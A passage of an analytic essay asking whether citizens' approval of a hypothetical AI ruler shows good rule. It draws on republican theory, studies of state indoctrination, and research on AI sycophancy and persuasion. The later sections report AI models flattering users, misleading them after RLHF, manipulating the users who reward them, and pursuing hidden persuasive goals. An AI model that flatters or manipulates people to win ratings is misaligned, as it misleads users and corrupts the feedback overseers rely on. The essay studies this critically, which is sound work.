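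The word "arbitrarily" matters because, as *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* explains, republicans don't oppose interference as such. In one of Pettit's later examples, a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. When he asks for it that evening and she refuses, she interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because he set the terms and can change them.

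Thomas Hobbes had held that a shut door to a tennis court is an obstacle only to a man who has decided to play. Berlin rejected this because it lets people become free by adapting their wants. In a 2011 paper in *Ethics*, Pettit argued that Berlin should have gone further, because Berlin's own view lets people become free by ingratiating themselves with whoever controls the doors.

| Is the prisoner free to choose between staying and leaving? | He no longer wants to leave | He charms the guard into leaving the door unlocked |
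|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Yes | Yes |
| Berlin | No | Yes |
| Pettit | No | No |

Applied to the steward, the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. People don't become free to choose something by ceasing to want it.
2. Winning the goodwill of whoever controls their options doesn't make them free either.
3. So people are free in a choice only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in it.
4. The steward has unchecked power to interfere in its citizens' choices about where to live and what work to do.
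5. So citizens aren't free in those choices, even if the steward never interferes in them.
6. Contentment and approval don't put a check on the steward's power.
7. So no amount of contentment or approval makes citizens free.

The argument's weakest step is the move from adaptation to ingratiation. A prisoner who stops wanting to leave still can't leave, but one who charms the guard can walk out. Pettit would say that the charming prisoner still doesn't have the option of leaving, only the option of leaving if the guard allows it, which he could lose if the guard's mood changed. That seems right if the guard might change his mind, but much less obvious if he never would.

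These premises also don't show that the steward's power is unacceptable. That conclusion requires the further premise that power over people is acceptable only if it leaves them free. Someone could agree that the citizens are unfree and still think that good hospitals justify the steward's power.

The argument covers influence as well as force. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a draft for a seminar at New York University, Pettit counts removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option as interference, along with threatening to do any of these. If the assistant falsely tells a woman that a coastal town has no hospital, it interferes with her choice of where to live, even though she is still legally free to move there. A steward that has never lied to her can still dominate her if it could lie without anyone stopping it.

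Changing the steward's character therefore wouldn't help, but giving citizens control over it might. They could have the right to dismiss it by vote, and courts could overrule it in the meantime. The steward would still interfere in their lives, much as the friend does by keeping the key. However, a steward that edited the news before every vote would have power over the vote meant to check it.

### Whether only the risk matters

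In 1785 the philosopher William Paley complained that people who talked this way confused liberty with the safeguards that protect it. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* treats Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter as his modern successors. They hold that people's freedom depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with them, as *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains. On this view, power that nobody will ever use does not reduce anyone's freedom.

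Kramer imagines a giant who is stronger and cleverer than everyone in the nearby village. The giant could rule the villagers, but he prefers to live alone in the hills. It seems strange to say that the villagers are unfree just because he exists. If his existence doesn't make them unfree, a steward that was certain never to misuse its power might not make its citizens unfree either.

Kramer and Ian Carter can still explain much of what is wrong with having a kindly master, because they count combinations of actions as well as single ones. A slave might be able to insult her master on Saturday or visit her sister on Sunday, but not both. If the steward's citizens have to stay polite to keep their flats, they have lost some combinations too. The philosopher Jonah Goldwater argues more generally that supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. For example, even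 the kindest master relied on laws that would return a slave who left.

The risk view is also harder for a steward to satisfy than it may seem. If the steward has a 1 per cent chance of turning bad each year, the chance that it does so within fifty years is about 39 per cent. Reducing the annual chance to 0.1 per cent lowers this to about 5 per cent, but twenty years without misuse can't show that the annual risk is anywhere near that low. If the annual risk is constant, such a record is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk of up to 14 per cent a year.

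In practice, then, someone who cares only about risk should probably want many of the same checks as Pettit. The two views differ clearly only when the risk is almost zero and people know it. Contentment today is poor evidence that the risk is that low, because it is poor evidence of what the steward will do in thirty years.

Pettit replies to the risk view that a slave who flatters her master can lower the chance of interference but doesn't become any freer. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that his response to Kramer and Ian Carter runs into difficulty when people see their domination as in their best interests. He may have to concede that it doesn't limit their freedom. That concession would be damaging here, since the steward's contented citizens could well see its power this way.

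### Whether domination is the real complaint

Niko Kolodny, a political philosopher at Berkeley, agrees that something is wrong with having a kindly master but doubts that domination explains it. One of his objections is that nobody could escape domination as Pettit defines it. Other citizens can protect a woman from the steward only if together they can overpower it, and then they can presumably overpower her too. Pettit can reply that a crowd of strangers isn't yet an agent with a will of its own, but the crowd could become one fairly quickly.

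In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that people's real complaint in such cases is often about being made another person's inferior. This explains why the slave of a kindly master has a complaint and the villagers near the giant may not, since he lives apart from them and nobody treats him as their superior.

On Kolodny's account, if an AI steward isn't a person and every citizen is equally subject to it, perhaps nobody is ranked below anyone else. Being ruled by it might be more like living with a harsh climate than having a master. Kolodny's objection would return if a company or a small group of officials could instruct the steward, because those people would be above everyone else. Pettit's view doesn't depend in the same way on the ruler being a person, but it does require the steward to be an agent that can interfere.

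### What a reliably benevolent ruler takes away

A consequentialist, who judges arrangements by their results, will ask what difference any of this makes to the citizens. Pettit gave three answers in *Republicanism*. People under someone's power live with uncertainty, they have to keep anticipating what that person wants, and everyone knows that they are subordinate.

Uncertainty and constant anticipation are harms, and a survey could miss them if people had got used to them. But a reliably benevolent steward might not impose them. Citizens who rightly trusted it wouldn't worry about next year, and if it didn't care about flattery they wouldn't need to flatter it. Subordination would remain, but a hedonist would say it does no harm if it bothers nobody.

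Republicans have to say that unchecked power matters even if nobody minds it. This is easier to believe about slavery than about a steward, partly because real slavery was so brutal that it is hard to imagine without the cruelty. But there is also a practical reason to care, which is that the citizens may one day disagree with the steward about something important, and if they have no power over it, they can only ask it to do what they want.

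Suppose a meter recorded every citizen's contentment without error, and the steward could not influence either the meter or the contentment. A hedonist would learn most of what she wanted to know from it, but a republican would still need to find out who could dismiss the steward, whether a court could overrule it and whose orders the police would follow. Every citizen could be perfectly content whether a majority could dismiss the steward next month or nobody could ever dismiss it.

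## How far rulers have changed what people believe and want

People who treat private approval as evidence need to know how far rulers can change sincere attitudes, because a secret ballot can't show whether a ruler's influence produced that approval. A republican can object to the steward's power without knowing whether it has changed anyone's mind. Economists have tried to measure such changes by comparing people exposed to a particular kind of influence from a ruler with similar people who weren't.

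### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, nearly every Chinese province introduced a new high school curriculum, including a politics textbook that the government hoped would shape pupils' views. The provinces switched in different years. Pupils who started high school just before the switch used the old book for all three years, and those who started a year later used the new one.

Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used this timing to estimate the textbook's effect. They surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. For example, if trust in officials rose by 5 points between two school years in a province that switched textbooks, and by 1 point over the same period in a province that didn't, they would attribute the 4-point difference to the new textbook.

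Students who had used the new book trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Attitudes on these subjects moved by about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers differ. On a typical question, about 8 per cent of the students who would otherwise not have held the government's preferred view adopted it because of the book. For more than a quarter of the questions, the share was more than 20 per cent.

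Pupils who started school a year apart lived under the same government, and its officials were no more honest for the younger pupils, so better government can't explain the extra trust. Some of it may have come from accurate information. The word "election" appears twice in the old book and 120 times in the new one, and students who used the new book knew more about China's local elections.

The students may have given the answers they thought were expected. Cantoni and colleagues didn't use a list experiment to check, but they have other reasons to think the answers were sincere. Students answered privately online, and 65 per cent rated their trust in local government 3 or lower out of 5. The effect wasn't significantly different among more cautious students, and trust in banks and foreign investors didn't change.

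However, only 18.6 per cent of the students invited took part. The team later went to the dormitories and surveyed 347 students who had not answered the first time. Their results showed effects in the same direction as the original survey on 8 of 12 topics, which is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce at least that many matches about one time in five. But the results for trust in officials, which matter most here, were very similar in both groups.

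The reform also failed in some of its aims. It had no clear effect on national identity, and support for protecting the environment moved slightly in the wrong direction, though that could be due to chance.

### Childhood under the Nazis

The Chinese students had left school one to four years before the survey. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for effects after more than half a century. They used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans seven questions about Jews, and counted people as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to three of them.

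About 9 per cent of Germans born in the 1930s were committed antisemites, compared with 3.6 per cent of other Germans, after allowing for differences such as education. Part of the gap exists because younger Germans are more tolerant, but the share was still 3.9 percentage points higher than among others born before 1950. The 1930s group's average attitude was also more hostile, by 0.35 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

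Fear of the ruler can't explain these answers, because the regime had been gone for over fifty years and antisemitism had become shameful. But people born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat as children, and no group of Germans the same age grew up without Nazi schools. The case for indoctrination therefore depends partly on where the effect was largest.

Growing up under the Nazis increased antisemitism most in places where openly antisemitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that the Nazi message worked best where prejudice already existed. But their estimates also imply that this upbringing raised the share of committed antisemites by about 4 percentage points even where those parties had won no votes, and by about 8 points where they had averaged 10 per cent of the vote.

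The number of radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members in a town made no difference to the size of the effect. Voigtländer and Voth infer that schools and the Hitler Youth were responsible. That is plausible, but they reached it by elimination, since every German town had both, which left none for comparison.

### East Germans and the state

East Germany's government shaped what people wanted without keeping their support. Even after the regime fell, East Germans had different ideas from West Germans about what a government should do.

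In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a survey that asked the same Germans in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private organisations should provide financial security for groups such as the sick and the unemployed. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to choose the state than West Germans of similar age, income and education. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

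The gap had narrowed by 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years if it kept closing at the same speed. They attributed about two-thirds of the narrowing to people changing their minds and a third to young people replacing the old.

That forecast now looks too optimistic. The survey included the question again in 2017, 27 years after reunification, and by then the gap was narrowing much more slowly. Individuals had almost stopped changing their minds, so most of the further change came from younger generations replacing older ones. At the pace of 2002 to 2017, East and West Germans would need another 98 years to agree on state support for the sick. Even among Germans born in the 1990s, those with East German parents were more likely to want the state to support families and the old.

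One objection is that East and West Germans were never closely comparable. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that many social and economic differences along the later border existed before the Second World War. About a fifth of the East's population also left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left differed from those who stayed.

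Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had already answered the migration argument. If the gap existed only because people who disliked state intervention had left, the East Germans who stayed should not have changed their minds after 1990, but they did. This seems a good answer for the part of the gap that closed, but it is less convincing for the part that remains, some of which may be older than communism.

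Even the part of the change in attitudes that communism caused may not have come from propaganda. Some East Germans may have grown used to state provision, and others may have thought that parts of it worked well. Someone who prefers state pensions after receiving one has arguably learned something, so we can't tell from the size of a change in attitude how much of it was manipulation.

### Uncensored news in Beijing

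Researchers can measure a ruler's influence more directly by removing part of it. Chen and Yang did this in a field experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018). They gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access to software that bypasses China's internet censorship. For four months, they also used small rewards to encourage some of this group to visit blocked Western news sites.

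Nearly half the students given only free access never used the software, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Students who were also encouraged with rewards did read the foreign news, and kept reading it after the rewards stopped. About 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended.

Reading the news also left them better informed about events that the Chinese media had censored, less satisfied with the government and more pessimistic about the economy. When Chen and Yang ranked all the students on these measures together, access and encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile. On a bell curve, that is about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the size of the new textbooks' effect in the other direction.

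The students seem to have lacked interest in the foreign news because they underestimated how useful it would be. Fear probably wasn't the reason, since small rewards would hardly have overcome a serious fear of punishment. If that's right, a steward wouldn't need to ban independent reporting to limit its effect, because it might be enough that people had no particular reason to look for it.

Information also spread slowly. When one student knew about a censored event, her roommate became about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang estimate that censorship would survive even if many more students received free access. But if all of them also received encouragement, enough would read the news to inform the whole student population. The experiment didn't make students more likely to protest, though more of them planned to study abroad.

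### The case for limited persuasion

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to persuade than these results might suggest. They compare a message with what they already believe, and consider whether its source is competent and means well. He thinks propaganda succeeds mainly when it tells people something they were already inclined to accept.

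In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic Nazi radio broadcasts increased hostile acts against Jews in places with a history of antisemitism, but backfired in places with little such history.

Schools may be able to change beliefs that radio can't. Growing up under the Nazis seems to have made people more antisemitic even where support for antisemitic parties had been low. The results for radio and schooling are not directly comparable, because Adena's team studied what people did during the 1930s, while Voigtländer and Voth studied what people who were children then believed sixty years later. But adults could ignore a broadcast or argue with it, while a seven-year-old had to go to school and knew much less that might contradict the teacher.

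Election campaigns are also bad at changing minds. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on American voters. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. Some early contact persuaded people, but the effect faded before election day.

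This is strong evidence about campaigns, but a steward's situation would be very different. An American voter usually knows the candidates' parties and hears from the opposing campaign within days. The same leaflet might work better if there were no opposing campaign and the voter had studied the leaflet's arguments for three years at school.

Mercier's account also has some difficulty explaining the effect of the Chinese textbooks. The students knew that the Communist Party shapes the curriculum, and they had internet access, but they still came to trust officials more. He could reply that they had little reason to doubt a mildly reassuring account of officials they had never met. That would leave a steward plenty of room to influence opinion, because any given citizen can't see most of what a government does.

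### How much private approval is still worth

None of these studies measured approval of a ruler directly, but a rough calculation shows how changes of this size would affect it. Suppose, as before, that 90 per cent of citizens would privately approve of the steward under good rule and 30 per cent under bad rule, a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that opinions follow a bell curve, and that a bad steward can shift them in its favour by as much as each of these influences shifted attitudes. For East Germany, the table uses the 1997 gap between East and West Germans.

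| Influence on citizens under bad rule | Shift in standard deviations | Approval under bad rule | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% | 3.0 |
| New Chinese textbooks | 0.1 to 0.2 | 34% to 37% | 2.7 to 2.4 |
| Childhood under the Nazis | 0.3 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Life in East Germany | 0.38 to 0.47 | 44% to 48% | 2.0 to 1.9 |
| Enough to make approval worthless | 1.8 | 90% | 1.0 |

So influence of the size these studies found would make private approval considerably weaker evidence of good rule, but not worthless. To be as popular as a good steward, a bad one would have to move opinion about four times as far as the whole East German gap. This supports the political scientists who think it is worth finding out what people privately think of an authoritarian government.

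However, the table probably understates what rulers have done. Cantoni and colleagues compared one government textbook with another, so they measured the effect of a revision, not of Chinese political education as a whole. The Beijing experiment removed only part of the censorship, and only after the students had grown up under it.

A small change in the average can also hide a large change at the extremes. Germans born in the 1930s were moderately more hostile to Jews on average than other Germans, but more than twice as likely to be committed antisemites. A steward that needed a few devoted supporters to intimidate everyone else could get them from a fairly small shift in average opinion.

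These attitudes can also last much longer than the ruler who produced them. Some East Germans changed their minds within twelve years of reunification, but Germans born in the 1930s still held different attitudes from their neighbours after fifty years of democracy. Towns where Nazi indoctrination had worked best still had more antisemites among people born after 1975. Closing the steward's schools for a few years before a referendum would therefore do little to undo their effect on the voters.

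### A ruler with better tools

The rulers in these studies had crude methods. A textbook or broadcast gives everyone the same message, so a message that suits one town may backfire in the next. Adena found that the effect of propaganda depends on people's existing views. This limits what a radio station can do, but the steward's assistant would know what each citizen already believed and could choose an argument to match.

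The steward could also see when an argument had failed and try another the next day, whereas the Chinese government introduced its textbooks over six years and outside economists estimated their effect only later. Trials of persuasion by AI systems can test how much personal, repeated argument adds, but they last for minutes or weeks. No experiment has followed people taught by a single system from the age of five.

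It is therefore unclear how far the table's figures apply to an AI steward. Reaching 1.8 standard deviations would take far more influence than these studies found, which is some reason to doubt that it would be easy. But the figures don't establish an upper limit, because these rulers may each have done less than their means allowed, and none could hold a private conversation with every citizen.

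## Whether AI systems already win approval by influencing their users

AI chat assistants already talk privately with hundreds of millions of people. Users also judge the assistants they have just talked to, for example by giving a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and companies can use these ratings to train new models. Researchers can therefore test, on a small scale, whether people approve of an AI because it helped them or because of how it influenced them.

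### Flattery

Most of the experiments concern sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The team picked 2,000 posts in which readers had voted against the writer, and the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

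In an example from the study that The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, praised the person for intending to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 Americans to discuss a dispute from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Half got a version that took their side, and half got one that criticised what they had done. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

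Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, people in the two groups should have been in the right about equally often, so the extra approval must have come from how the AI talked to them. But the experiment had no neutral version, so the difference may reflect people's dislike of criticism more than their liking for flattery. The team found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

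Participants frequently described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair". In another experiment, the researchers told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their judgment just as much. Citizens who said they were sceptical of a steward's assistant might therefore be no harder to influence.

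### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of a newer OpenAI model. They told one to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly flattering, and one to be strongly flattering, and gave the fourth no special instructions. They asked each version factual questions and had a simulated user keep pushing a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each talked to one of the versions about policies such as a four-day working week and rated it on five-point scales.

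| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Rating for respect, compared with the accurate version | Rating for satisfaction, compared with the accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the accurate version least. But they didn't like the strongly flattering version significantly more than the version without instructions, perhaps because the version without instructions was already quite flattering. On one set of test questions, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 71.7 per cent of the time, while a neutral model would have agreed about half the time.

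People gave almost the same ratings to a model that kept 60 per cent of its answers right under pressure as to one that kept 9 per cent. They never saw the factual test, so the ratings don't show that they knowingly preferred wrong answers. They were rating a chat about policy, which gave them little sign of how the model would behave elsewhere. A steward's citizens would often be in the same position, since someone who enjoys asking the assistant about her garden learns nothing from it about whether the steward inspects dams properly.

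Naveed and Fain also can't say whether people disliked the accurate version's disagreement or its tone. Flattery did no obvious damage in their experiments. People changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they talked to. Another 198 people used the models for feedback on emails they had written, and the finished emails were about equally good, which might be because they were easy to write.

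### What people choose, and what they get from it

In one study, 54.6 per cent of people preferred to go on talking to a flattering AI after trying it alongside two others. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 Americans each discuss a personal problem briefly with a flattering AI, a neutral one and one that challenged the user's views. The AIs were unlabelled and came in random order.

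The other two averaged 22.7 per cent each, so learning that a user had chosen an AI multiplied the odds that it was the flattering one by 2.4. If flattering advice is worse than the alternatives, being chosen was evidence that an AI gave worse advice.

However, people who chose the flatterer were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. They said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Their choice may have been a good guide to which conversation they enjoyed, and misleading only if read as a judgment of the advice.

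Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Most of them had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, and the rest had none. The researchers chose topics where the user might be doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. After their conversations, people who had the flattering AI felt better and more understood than people who had the neutral one, and were more willing to act on its advice. But over the three weeks their emotional wellbeing was no better.

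People in the flattering group also became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with others as before, and their friends presumably hadn't changed, so the most likely explanation is that the AI had raised their standards. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points in the flattering group.

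This is nearly the reverse of an adaptive preference, because these users seem to have come to expect more, though only of other people. A steward could win approval the same way, by making the alternatives look worse. For example, citizens used to an assistant that never got tired or cross might find a human mayor unbearable.

The difference is small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and social satisfaction wasn't one of the study's main outcomes. The same team ran a further experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to a flattering AI didn't blame the other person more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. So some of the effect that Cheng's team found may have come from the critical version making people more apologetic.

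Two randomised trials from 2025 looked for lasting benefits from talking to an AI over time. One was Luettgau and colleagues' *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, and the other was Kirk and colleagues' study of relationships between people and AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither trial found any discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or wellbeing. So people do seem to like AI systems without gaining from them, but the gap is mainly a lack of benefit. Neither trial shows that people who liked their AI ended up less happy overall.

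### One and a half million conversations

These experiments used AI systems that researchers had told how to behave. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, instead studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude classify the conversations. On a four-level scale, more than 95 per cent of Claude's classifications in a test set were within one level of a human's.

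They looked for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, moral judgments that aren't really her own, or actions that don't fit her values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript usually doesn't show what happened to the person afterward. When a user said she had adopted a belief or acted on the advice, they counted the distortion as actual.

The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

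| What the AI may distort | A severe case | Thumbs-up rate when there was potential for distortion | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms that the government is plotting against the user | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgments | The user trusts only the AI to tell right from wrong | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | The user hands many of her personal decisions to the AI | Above average | Well below average |

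Severe cases are rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of the December conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about society and culture, and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

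As the last column of the table shows, people who had sent a message Claude wrote for them sometimes came back and said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition, and they rated those conversations badly. People who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it and rated the conversation well. This suggests that ratings can reveal harm that people notice, but not the harm of failing to notice something.

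But the method may have produced part of this pattern. The classifier had only the transcript, so it recognised distorted actions partly by users' regret and distorted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Such a remark is already close to a thumbs-up. A user who quietly came to believe something false, without thanking Claude, would not have appeared in the figures.

The users who rated conversations also chose to do so, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker reply. The experiments help because they randomly assigned people to flattering or franker versions, and the flattering versions still got better ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that potential for distortion became more common in rated conversations during 2025, but they couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or different people had started giving feedback.

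Claude usually gave these users what they had asked for, and it rarely invented falsehoods. More often, a user arrived with a suspicion and asked whether she was crazy. Claude told her she was right, which led her to a bigger suspicion. A steward that influenced citizens this way would make them more certain of what they already half believed, much as Nazi propaganda worked best where people were already prejudiced.

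### Whether people simply want to defer

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A man who can't find the words to end a relationship may be glad to have them written for him. Patients also let doctors make decisions for them, and few people think they are wrong to be grateful. If users want to hand over decisions, we should expect them to give good ratings to conversations in which they do so, and there is nothing wrong with that.

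This is probably true of many users. In Ibrahim's experiment, people picked the flattering AI after trying two others, whatever the topic, so they weren't choosing it for lack of alternatives. But when the same team surveyed 228 other people, they valued care and validation much more from friends and family than from an AI. People may therefore be choosing an AI for something they would have said they'd rather get elsewhere.

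The regrets are stronger evidence that deferring can be a mistake, because they come from people who deferred and saw the result. Sharma's team describe about 50 such cases in one group of conversations. That is very few, but users have little reason to go back and tell the AI whether they regret sending a message or are pleased with the result. Showing a random sample of users their conversations again a month later, and then asking what they think, would be much more informative than either their ratings or their regrets.

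Even a sincere wish to defer to the steward wouldn't make approval better evidence that it governs well. Someone who approves because she would rather not think about government hasn't learned anything about how well the steward governs.

### Training on approval

Ratings matter more if companies use them to train the next model. Companies often train a preference model to predict which of several replies people would prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. If people prefer flattery, the assistant may learn to flatter, even though nobody intended it.

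Experiments on older models gave reason to expect that AI systems would win approval by influencing their users. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right without making the answers more accurate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the few users who rewarded it and to behave well with everyone else, so an average rating would have hidden the problem.

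OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. In tests before the launch, users had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a more recent preference model rewards disempowering replies, such as telling a user what to value instead of helping her work it out. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from groups of increasing size. Suppose 40 per cent of the answers to a prompt are disempowering and the model picks the best of four. If it always scores disempowering answers higher than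 the others, it will pick one 87 per cent of the time. If it always scores them lower, it will pick one only when all four are disempowering, which happens 3 per cent of the time. If its scores are unrelated to disempowerment, it will pick one 40 per cent of the time.

Using the real preference model to pick from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This is mildly reassuring, because users' raw ratings suggested that the share would rise. The company had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset users' taste for flattery.

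The result is also weak. The prompts were artificial, and the model that judged the answers sometimes treated very similar ones differently. Picking the best of 32 answers also applies much less optimization pressure than a full training run. And a preference model that neither favors nor penalizes disempowering answers won't remove the ones Claude already gives.

### Persuasion

An AI steward would sometimes need to change people's minds, not just agree with them as a flatterer does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems reliably persuaded people more than human experts did, including world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their own topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times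 as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. However, the fundraisers had to type, which may not be how they work best.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It could produce far more information than a person in the same time. When the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it.

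A steward that knows every citizen could tailor its arguments to each one, but it may not need to. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that earlier research disagrees about how much tailoring helps, and that one large study found factual detail mattered more. If that is right, a steward could be very persuasive without knowing anything about the person it was talking to, as long as it had a large supply of facts in its favour. Almost any government that has lasted twenty years could find some. Forty true facts about new clinics would inform a citizen, but they would be weak evidence that the steward is good, because a bad steward could have found forty too.

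Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation directly, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as turning someone against a policy. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and another not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A third group of people read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

In the conversations about policy, the version with manipulative instructions used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 per cent of its replies, while the other version still used them in 8.8 per cent. Both strengthened people's opinions and won petition signatures more often than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. The manipulative version did better than the other in some other cases, such as reversing people's preferences between two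 food supplements.

The policy result suggests that banning manipulation might do little to make citizens' approval better evidence, since a steward that obeyed the ban could be just as persuasive. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so a steward tested in one country might be much more persuasive in another.

None of these experiments had an AI argue for itself. People may be more suspicious of a system that asks for their support than of one that asks them to help children.

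### From users to citizens

Some of the differences between using a chat assistant and living under a steward make approval of the steward look safer from this kind of influence. Citizens judge a government partly by things they can see for themselves, such as whether a flooded house gets repaired or how long they wait for an operation, and flattery can't change those. None of these studies measured what people thought of an AI with that kind of responsibility.

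However, people in Cheng's experiment discussed disputes they had been part of, and eight rounds with a flattering AI still moved their judgment by a point on a seven-point scale. Most citizens know much less about a national budget than about their own quarrels, so they would be less able to check what the assistant told them.

The measured effects are modest. Three weeks of flattery moved social satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations. If it moved opinion of a bad steward by the same amount, a citizen's private approval would become weaker evidence, with its likelihood ratio falling from 3 to about 2.4. The new Chinese textbooks might have weakened such evidence by about as much. Nobody knows whether the effect would keep growing. The feeling of being understood did grow over the three weeks, even though the AI forgot each conversation when it ended. A steward's assistant, by contrast,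 could remember everything a citizen had told it since childhood.

Users can also switch to a rival company's assistant, and nearly half of the people in Ibrahim's experiment preferred one of the other two AIs. A company that flatters its users too obviously may lose some of them and get bad publicity. A steward that ran the only assistant wouldn't face that pressure, and its citizens would have no franker assistant to compare it with.

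Researchers could also check these assistants against something other than users' ratings. Naveed and Fain had a list of correct answers, and Cheng's team had the votes of Reddit readers who had never spoken to the AI. Judged only by users' ratings, the most accurate model in Naveed and Fain's study would have looked like the worst.

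## Whether many approving judges add up to strong evidence

One citizen's approval may be weak evidence that the steward rules well, but a country has millions of citizens. Suppose each citizen judges the steward correctly 60 per cent of the time, and so has a 60 per cent chance of approving if it rules well and a 40 per cent chance if it rules badly. One approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If ten citizens judge independently and all approve, the combined ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. An observer who started at even odds would be 98 per cent sure that the steward rules well.

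This works only if the citizens' mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful if the same steward talks to all ten of them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

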